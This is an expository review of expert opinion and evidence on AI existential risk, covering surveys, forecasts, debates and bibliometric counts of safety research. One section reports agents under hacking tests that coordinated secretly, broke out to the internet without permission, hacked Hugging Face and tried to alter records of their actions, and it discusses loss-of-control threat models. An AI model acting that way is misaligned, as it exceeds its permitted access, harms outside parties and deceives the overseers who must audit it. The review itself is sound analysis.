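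The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the one-sentence statement it announced. It described the danger as being on the scale of nuclear war and credited the signatories with "establishing" extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Staff confirmed signatures by email or in person, so the names are genuine, but nobody recorded how many people declined to sign. The press release mentions that the leaders of Meta, where LeCun then worked, did not sign. An organiser can find 160 willing academics in a profession of tens of thousands whether or not most of the others agree.

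The statement's declared aims were to make these concerns easier to voice and to show experts how many others shared them. Judged by those modest aims, the list of signatories is informative. The 2015 open letter had avoided the word "extinction", and in 2016 Open Philanthropy still heard that researchers feared being linked with MIRI. By 2023, a professor with no tie to either organization could publicly endorse a statement that used the word, alongside respected colleagues.

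Contributors to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, summarise research for governments without endorsing a shared position. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others likely, and others improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. The contributors to the 2026 edition include Hinton and Russell, but also Thomas Dietterich, the York safety engineer John McDermid, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known sceptics. Their presence is evidence that both sides take the subject seriously enough to review it together.

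### Good's explosion with numbers in it

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors, who include Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz, apply Good's 1965 argument to AI systems that already do a growing share of AI research. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can start using a better program almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build.

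They estimate that OpenAI could run an automated workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. The company has enough computing power to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems.

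Good never showed that improvement would not get harder too quickly. Chan and colleagues deal with this gap using a model from economics. Let A be the quality of the software. Once AI systems do all the research, and if nothing else holds them back, A grows at the rate

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how fast new ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below. Averages from an earlier study by Ho and Whitfill give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and AI systems do a year's worth of today's research in five weeks.

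If λ were 0.8 instead, each doubling would take 16 per cent longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. The data do not rule this out, because in two of the three areas of AI research that Ho and Whitfill studied, the 90 per cent range for r extends well below 1. They measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who published papers. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to new ideas may have come from bigger machines.

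Chan and colleagues admit these weaknesses and list things that could hold the process back, including training runs that take three months or more and tasks that AI still cannot do. Computing power for experiments may be the most important limit. If researchers have to test each new idea at a scale that grows in step with the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the data to check this, which is a main reason Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how far AI research has been automated.

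Thirteen of the 22 give a university affiliation, one of whom also works for Anthropic. Three work only for companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft), and six belong to think tanks and similar organisations. The university group includes a philosopher, Hilary Greaves, and an economist, Anton Korinek, as well as computer scientists. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026). At least ten of the 22 had signed the 2023 statement, so the paper brought in few new names. Unlike the statement, it makes an argument with specific points that others can dispute, such as the value of r.

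### Forty years to electrify a factory

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the most developed reply to forecasts of this kind in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt the product are separate steps, and that the last is slow. Factories took about forty years to benefit from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

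Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when hospitals used it. They apply this experience to existential risk, arguing that an AI will have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a machine that takes instructions too literally will fail at that stage. They add that people can limit what a system may access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs without solving alignment for a superintelligence.

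The argument is strong for hospitals and factories but weaker for AI companies, where the cycle that Chan and colleagues describe would take place. Anthropic reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. These are the company's own figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but the reported change took only 16 months. A company also doesn't have to persuade outside customers before it uses its own system for research.

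Chan and colleagues concede in turn that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because somebody still has to run experiments, find materials and comply with regulations. So the two groups could both be right for a while, with very rapid progress inside a few companies and slow change elsewhere. The dispute over existential risk then depends on whether a system could do catastrophic damage before society had decided to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards assume that people decide how much access a system gets, but a system could gain access without permission by breaking into a network.

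### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, who founded an independent AI research institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, object to existential risk as a subject. In March 2023 they and two co-authors answered an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the letter dwelt on imaginary dangers and ignored how companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds also shifts responsibility from the people who build and sell AI to the AI itself.

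*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps. For each supposed effect of extinction talk, such as more hype and investment, it examines whether the effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it leads anyone to neglect present harms. ChatGPT attracted investment, and that rapid investment may then have made people worry about extinction, rather than the extinction talk driving the investment.

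Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present social harm or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

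The result is evidence against the idea that readers have a limited capacity for worry, but we can infer little from it about institutions, whose attention is limited. A committee with ten hours for AI, for example, has to divide them among the risks it considers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms harder to see.

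Wang gives examples from policy. A 2022 White House blueprint treated discrimination as a safety issue, whereas SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. An AI system could satisfy either standard and violate the other. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit fake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" These cases show that officials had to choose what safety meant. To show that talk of extinction reduced what they did about present harms, someone would have to estimate what they would have done without it, and neither side has done so.

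### Who benefits from the warnings?

On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. That suspicion has grown as more money has come to be at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to sell shares to the public soon, and sceptics told AFP that frightening warnings make a product look powerful and worth investing in. TVW reports that others fear rules that only the largest firms could afford to follow.

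The companies' conduct is mixed evidence. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Chan and colleagues want auditors inside the leading companies and limits on how fast capabilities may grow, which the companies would probably find expensive. They would apply the heaviest requirements to frontier firms, which partly answers the worry about small competitors.

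A financial interest is a good reason to discount what a company says about its own products, including any claim that its AI is harmless. But it is a poor explanation of the whole debate, because Wiener, Good and MIRI gave their warnings before any of these companies existed, and Hinton left a well-paid job to give his. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly put the risk that AI kills everyone over the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Readers can reasonably doubt the number, but his employer alone is not enough reason to call it insincere. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, gave AFP a better reason to doubt it, calling such percentages "absolutely unscientific". He considers the situation controllable but still wants governments to regulate.

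### Two readings of the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 of them were supposed to work separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got on to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Anthropic then disclosed that its own agents had broken into outside organisations.

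Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of AI systems circumventing containment. They fear that more capable agents could keep running on computers outside their owners' reach, and that such a loss of control could, at the extreme, end in human extinction.

In September, UW News' *Q&A* (2026) asked five University of Washington researchers about the incidents. Franziska Roesner, a computer security specialist, was somewhat alarmed, though not by the prospect of a runaway machine. She thought the companies had built complicated, connected systems without standard safeguards and auditing, and that the outcome would not surprise any security expert. Noah Smith, a computer scientist, said that people had heard about the models escaping but did not know enough about how they had been contained. He pointed to Anthropic's own analysis, which found that the behaviour depended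 heavily on the tools and access the models had.

Ryan Calo, who works on law and technology, found the timing suspicious. He wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to seem as frightening as Anthropic's, but still called the behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah, an information scientist, half agreed with Gebru about distraction and agreed with Hinton about the security threat. He thought the two views were compatible because present harms and dangerous hacks can both be real. A university press office chose these five people, so their answers show a range of opinion but not how common each view is.

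Both explanations fit what happened in July. If poor safeguards were the only cause, properly isolated networks and routine audits should stop such break-ins even as the agents improve. If the agents' growing ability was also a cause, each generation will need stronger isolation than the last, and that isolation may eventually fail. Chan and colleagues recommend testing such systems on networks with no outside connection, which would also make sense if Roesner's explanation is correct.

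## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

Researchers who survey every author at a major conference can estimate how common an opinion is if enough authors reply, which a press office can't do by questioning five people it has picked. The best-known survey questions are about extinction or a permanent loss of human power, so they concern AI safety in the narrow sense. Questions about whether society should do more safety research use the broad sense.

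### Four surveys of conference authors

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. It looks up the email addresses of people who published at leading AI conferences the year before and writes to each of them. The first two surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The later two added three more conferences and a journal.

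The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts published the newest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, 21 months after the participants answered. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the report's main results.

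| Survey | Invited | Replies | Response rate | "Extremely bad" outcome (median / mean) | Extinction or disempowerment (median / mean) | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% / – | not asked | 49% |
| 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% / 14% | 5% / – | 68% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% / 9% | 5% / 16.2% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | – | 10% / 18.3% | – |

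The "extremely bad" column comes from a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants assumed such machines would exist and divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022, AI Impacts added a direct question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the next column shows the answers.

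The median answer to the direct question doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when few people change their minds. Across all versions of the question, the share of participants who gave a probability of at least 10 per cent rose from about 47 per cent in 2023 to 51 per cent in 2024, which was enough to double the median. Some of this rise may reflect a change in who replied, since the response rate fell by a third.

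### How one question gives both 5 and 16.2 per cent

In 2023, 1,321 people answered the most general version of the direct question. Their median was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. Ten invented answers show how both can be true:

0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2. The two most worried people account for 120 of the 162 points. Without the person who answered 80, the mean would fall to about 9 and the median would stay at 5.

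The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean is more useful to someone who has to act on all the answers without knowing whose is right. Researchers also disagree widely, which neither figure shows. In 2022, a quarter of participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and nearly half put it at 10 per cent or more.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts gave each participant in 2023 one of three versions of the direct question, chosen at random:

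| What AI might do | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Do so within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Do so because people cannot control it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. When the 2022 answers showed the same inconsistency, AI Impacts offered two explanations. It might have been chance, since only about 150 people had answered each version of the question, or people might judge a detailed story more likely because it is easier to picture. The inconsistency appeared again in 2023 with several times as many people, which makes chance a weaker explanation.

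In the same survey, the five-outcome question produced a mean of only 9 per cent, even though respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised the figure, if anything. People may give a lower number when they also have to assign probabilities to good and middling outcomes.

Wording matters even more for forecasts of timing. In 2023, participants' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The year for every *occupation* was 2116, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 2024 survey still found a gap of 56 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

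In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of those who answered, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. These surveys support rough claims like this one, but they cannot settle whether researchers think the risk is 5 per cent or 15.

### The people who did not reply

About 85 per cent of the people whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not take part. Let r be the share of invited people who reply, and p the share of those who give at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If nobody else would have said the same, the share among everyone invited is r × p. If everybody else would have, it is r × p + (1 − r). With r = 0.15 and p = 0.40, these limits are

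0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 and 0.06 + 0.85 = 0.91.

The true share could therefore be anywhere from 6 to 91 per cent. The 2024 survey had a lower response rate, so its range is wider, from about 5 to 95 per cent. A bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

These limits assume nothing about the people who did not respond, and the extremes are unlikely. Among participants, 40 per cent held the view. For the true share to be 20 per cent, only about 16 per cent of those who did not respond could hold it, so the two groups would have to differ a great deal.

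In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives her reasons for thinking that they do not:

- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also offered $50 to everyone, which should attract people with no interest in the subject.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction.
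- Participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.
- People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their absence lowered the result.

Seniority made little difference either. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but 59 per cent of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all participants. The figure was 48 per cent for people with at least 20 years in their field.

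The answers from people who had barely considered the subject are the best evidence against serious bias, because they have no cause to promote. But this check supports only the median. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to reply, and a few high answers can raise the mean considerably. Many respondents had also given the subject little thought. Those who have only heard it come up in conversation a few times are guessing, and Grace recommends treating the figures as rough estimates.

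### What the call for more safety research means

The share of survey participants who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. Nearly all of this rise came by the end of summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Its examples included formal verification, making systems easier to interpret, and research on long-term existential risks. Half of the participants in 2023 also saw an example about bias, which made no difference to the results. The 70 per cent therefore measures support for AI safety broadly defined, and could include researchers who worry only about unfair hiring software.

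Another question, closer to the narrow sense, asked participants about Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31 per cent thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 30 per cent thought it less valuable. Many researchers evidently accept that the problem is real but do not think their colleagues should drop other work for it.

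More than half of those asked also said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. This is compatible with the answers about extinction, because a researcher can take one danger seriously and still think the public worries about the wrong things. When AI Impacts listed eleven possible harms, 86 per cent of participants said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other harm.

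Asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent of respondents chose a slower one, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. In October 2026 the technology site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small and used a different question, so it is weak evidence that opinion has changed since 2023.

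### Eighty fellows and two conclusions

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had been on the sceptical AAAI panel, polled the society's fellows, who are established researchers it has honoured. He asked when they expected superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, and 80 of the 193 fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said it would never arrive.

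Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 per cent of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that experts did not consider it a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that researchers were worried, and that Etzioni had asked about timing instead of danger.

The same answers show that 75 per cent expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. The 67.5 per cent who answered "more than 25 years" count towards both totals, and the disagreement is about how to interpret their answer. A danger 30 years away may not matter to someone deciding what to work on this year, but it is urgent to someone who thinks a solution will take 30 years to find. Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll could not support Etzioni's conclusion, but it also could not show that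 the fellows were worried.

Other surveys have produced lower or vaguer figures than those of AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues list several:

- In 2019, 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave a median of 2 per cent for an extremely bad outcome.
- In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. About 5 per cent of the people in the target group had replied.
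- Also in 2022, a forecasting study asked about human extinction from AI by 2100. AI specialists gave a median of 3 per cent, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent.
- In 2023, 72 per cent of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would lead, and 17 per cent were pessimistic.

The poll of professors comes closest to measuring opinion in academic computer science, but people who are optimistic about AI may still worry about it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

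### Does knowing the arguments make researchers worry?

In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their views. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to philosophical writing.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews, then turned the top nine into statements for a new survey. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts, and participants in an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship participants made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

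Field first asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence, Bostrom's version of Omohundro's drives, well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Forty-seven per cent knew the AI alignment problem well or fairly well. But many were also unfamiliar with some standard machine-learning ideas. For example, 41 per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model.

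Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Respondents who knew of instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation (−0.23) accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

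Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. The link could equally run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers may also account for much of the link, since even a small group can produce a weak correlation across a whole sample if its answers differ enough from everyone else's. They made up 9 per cent of the sample, knew the terms, and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated. Their average agreement was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics.

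People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis.

Field's survey also tested cause and effect by giving each person one of four texts at random, including a passage by Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk, then asking for their opinions again. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts were too small to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the theory that sceptics have simply not heard the arguments, because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and a short passage cannot replace years of reading.

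### Universities and companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about their views on Good's intelligence explosion. Seven worked at one of five leading AI companies, four had left one of those companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

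Twenty of the 25 researchers called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would speed up every other danger. Many also feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it.

Field and colleagues looked for people who worked on this subject, and invited 182 researchers they found through papers on self-improving AI, workshops on related subjects, personal contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore describes a group of specialists and can't be generalised to 80 per cent of AI researchers. The team also sought out people who disagreed with one another, which makes the interviews more useful for understanding the reasons behind each view.

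The clearest division was between researchers at companies and those at universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly expected a fairly direct path from coding assistants to systems that do AI research on their own. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more doubtful about explosive growth. One doctoral student argued that present language models could not produce ideas that transform a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

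The interviewees explained the division in several ways:

- Company researchers said that they had watched systems improve quickly and had seen earlier objections fail one after another.
- Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to a culture of peer review that rewards criticism.
- Some sceptics noted that companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate.
- Several people at companies said that strong believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities to join them.

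Reputation also mattered. One doctoral student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while company researchers said their managers encouraged such discussion.

Company researchers' forecasts deserve more weight if they have seen evidence that academics have not, but the division may only reflect people who already held these views moving to companies. Anthropic's later figures on how much of its code AI writes favour the company researchers' view of automated programming, but they do not show that growth will be explosive.

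Researchers can doubt explosive growth and still think AI is dangerous. In Field's earlier survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). But only about 18 people from industry took part, and Field did not separate the leading companies from other employers, so the difference may mean nothing. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median probability given for human extinction or disempowerment was at least 5 per cent among both industry and university participants.

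No survey measures opinion inside the leading companies well. According to Portfolio, Grace's team thinks its newest sample probably contains too few researchers from these companies, because they publish less and less at the conferences where the team finds names. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the sample is not representative and has a disproportionate number of safety team members.

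### A panel of volunteers and an audience at Harvard

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 people, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Participants thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

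A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars. Humanity could recover from either, so the study measures AI safety in the broad sense, and its percentages are not comparable with answers about extinction.

Nor can anyone simply combine the 18 estimates. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be more than

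1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85.

But the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fall under dangerous capabilities and also under weapons and cyber attacks. If all the categories covered the same few events, the total could be little more than 21.5 per cent.

The 272 people were volunteers on an expert panel, and many are named as authors on the paper. Not all were computer scientists; one was the philosopher Simon Goldstein. The study therefore reports what a large group of people interested in AI risk concluded after discussion. Their conclusions may be well informed, but they do not represent the views of any profession.

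An event at Harvard shows how far an interested audience can differ from a broader group. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a short talk there on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university. They surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 of roughly 180 attendees who answered both times.

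Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was already about 50 per cent, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Afterwards it was about 70 per cent. Kestin and Soares had told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates, and AI had also advanced since 2023. But most of the audience had chosen to come and hear about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40 per cent in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

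This comparison helps AI Impacts' case. If its participants had been as self-selected as the Harvard audience, their median would probably have been far above 5 per cent. A milder selection bias could still have gone unnoticed.

The increase after the talk is weak evidence of whether Soares's arguments are correct. He gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten who described themselves as experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as people who did not, so this audience did not show the link that Field found between familiarity and concern.

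## What counts of papers and co-authors show

Researchers' papers show what they spend their time on, beyond what they say about AI risk in surveys. Bibliometrics measures a field through its papers, citations and co-authorships. The counts in this section use the broad sense of AI safety or one between the broad and narrow senses, and none covers existential risk research separately.

### From 34 papers to 1,282

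Silva and Oduro have the newest yearly counts, which cover every main-track paper that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The number rose 38-fold but the share only 13-fold, because the conferences had nearly tripled in size. AI ethics stayed at 5 to 7 per cent, and safety overtook it in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213.

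Silva and Oduro used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, the reliability and explanation of ordinary models, and everything else. They instructed it to keep doubtful cases. They then used a second version of the model, with longer instructions, to recheck the kept papers and drop those in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. This removed about a third of the safety candidates and left 2,182 over the six years.

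*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a count posted on the forum LessWrong, covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS but extends into 2026.

| Year | Silva and Oduro (ten conferences) | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (three conferences) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
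| 2026, without NeurIPS | – | 999 (8.3%) |

The two series agree closely, but both used DeepSeek models and almost the same four classes, which weakens the confirmation. Silva and Oduro provided a better check by rerunning samples with another company's model. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first stage in 98 per cent of cases, and on whether safety or ethics was central enough in 85 per cent. The second figure is less impressive because most papers passed that test, so the models would often have agreed by chance.

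Errors of this size cannot explain a 13-fold rise, but the rules for borderline cases may explain some of it. Silva and Oduro class an attack on an image classifier as reliability research and an attack on a language model as safety research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and language models in 2025 would therefore be counted as having moved into safety, even though both kinds of work use much the same skills.

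### How a paper comes to count as safety research

The oldest method is keyword search. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three academic databases for terms from eleven areas, including explainability, fairness and reward hacking. They adjusted each search until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant, but this figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the searches missed. They dropped some areas, such as verification, because no search returned a high enough share of relevant results.

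Keywords can also be ambiguous. "Alignment", for example, can mean lining up two medical images. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested a list of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety terms caught 91 per cent of the safety papers but wrongly accepted 41 per cent of the papers they should have rejected. For ethics, the figures were 80 and 56 per cent. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model to screen the papers the keywords accepted, and it rejected nearly half. This screening could not recover papers the keywords had missed. The keywords probably missed more papers than the test suggests, because the labelled safety and ethics papers came from the same literature surveys as the keywords.

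Papers can also be grouped by their citations. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, does this with a map of science that CSET built, in which papers linked by citations form clusters. CSET looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) and reward learning (having a machine learn what people want). This method can find a safety paper that uses none of the usual words. But a safety paper that mostly cites robotics may land in a robotics cluster, and a safety cluster will contain some papers about other things. CSET also chose the three areas in advance and acknowledged that they do not cover all safety research.

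ETO ran a classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database. To create the training data, CSET staff first labelled articles by hand according to ETO's definition. ETO then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and clues such as the year of publication, and kept those that were right at least 74 per cent of the time. It combined the rules' results to label many more articles and trained the classifier on these.

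A classifier of this kind can be accurate and still give a poor count, because safety papers are rare. Suppose 20,000 of a million AI articles are about safety. A classifier that finds them all but wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others would add 9,800 false positives, nearly a third of its total. ETO acknowledges that its model produces some false positives.

Researchers can also select papers by where they come from. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted everything published at AIES and FAccT as ethics. For safety, they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 from a list of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. This method includes preprints that the conference counts leave out, but it misses safety research by people outside the chosen groups. The totals of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers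 also can't measure the relative size of the two fields, because they depend on which sources Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose.

### Tens of thousands of articles

ETO's totals are far larger than those from the conferences. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, but the share was still about 2 per cent because AI research as a whole had grown too. The latest tables in ETO's *AI safety* list 11,829 US articles for 2019 to 2024, 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

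Most of the difference comes from how safety is defined. ETO includes explainability, unwanted bias, and methods that build a particular idea of fairness into a system. Its list of prominent clusters of safety research included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Silva and Oduro would put much of this under ethics or reliability.

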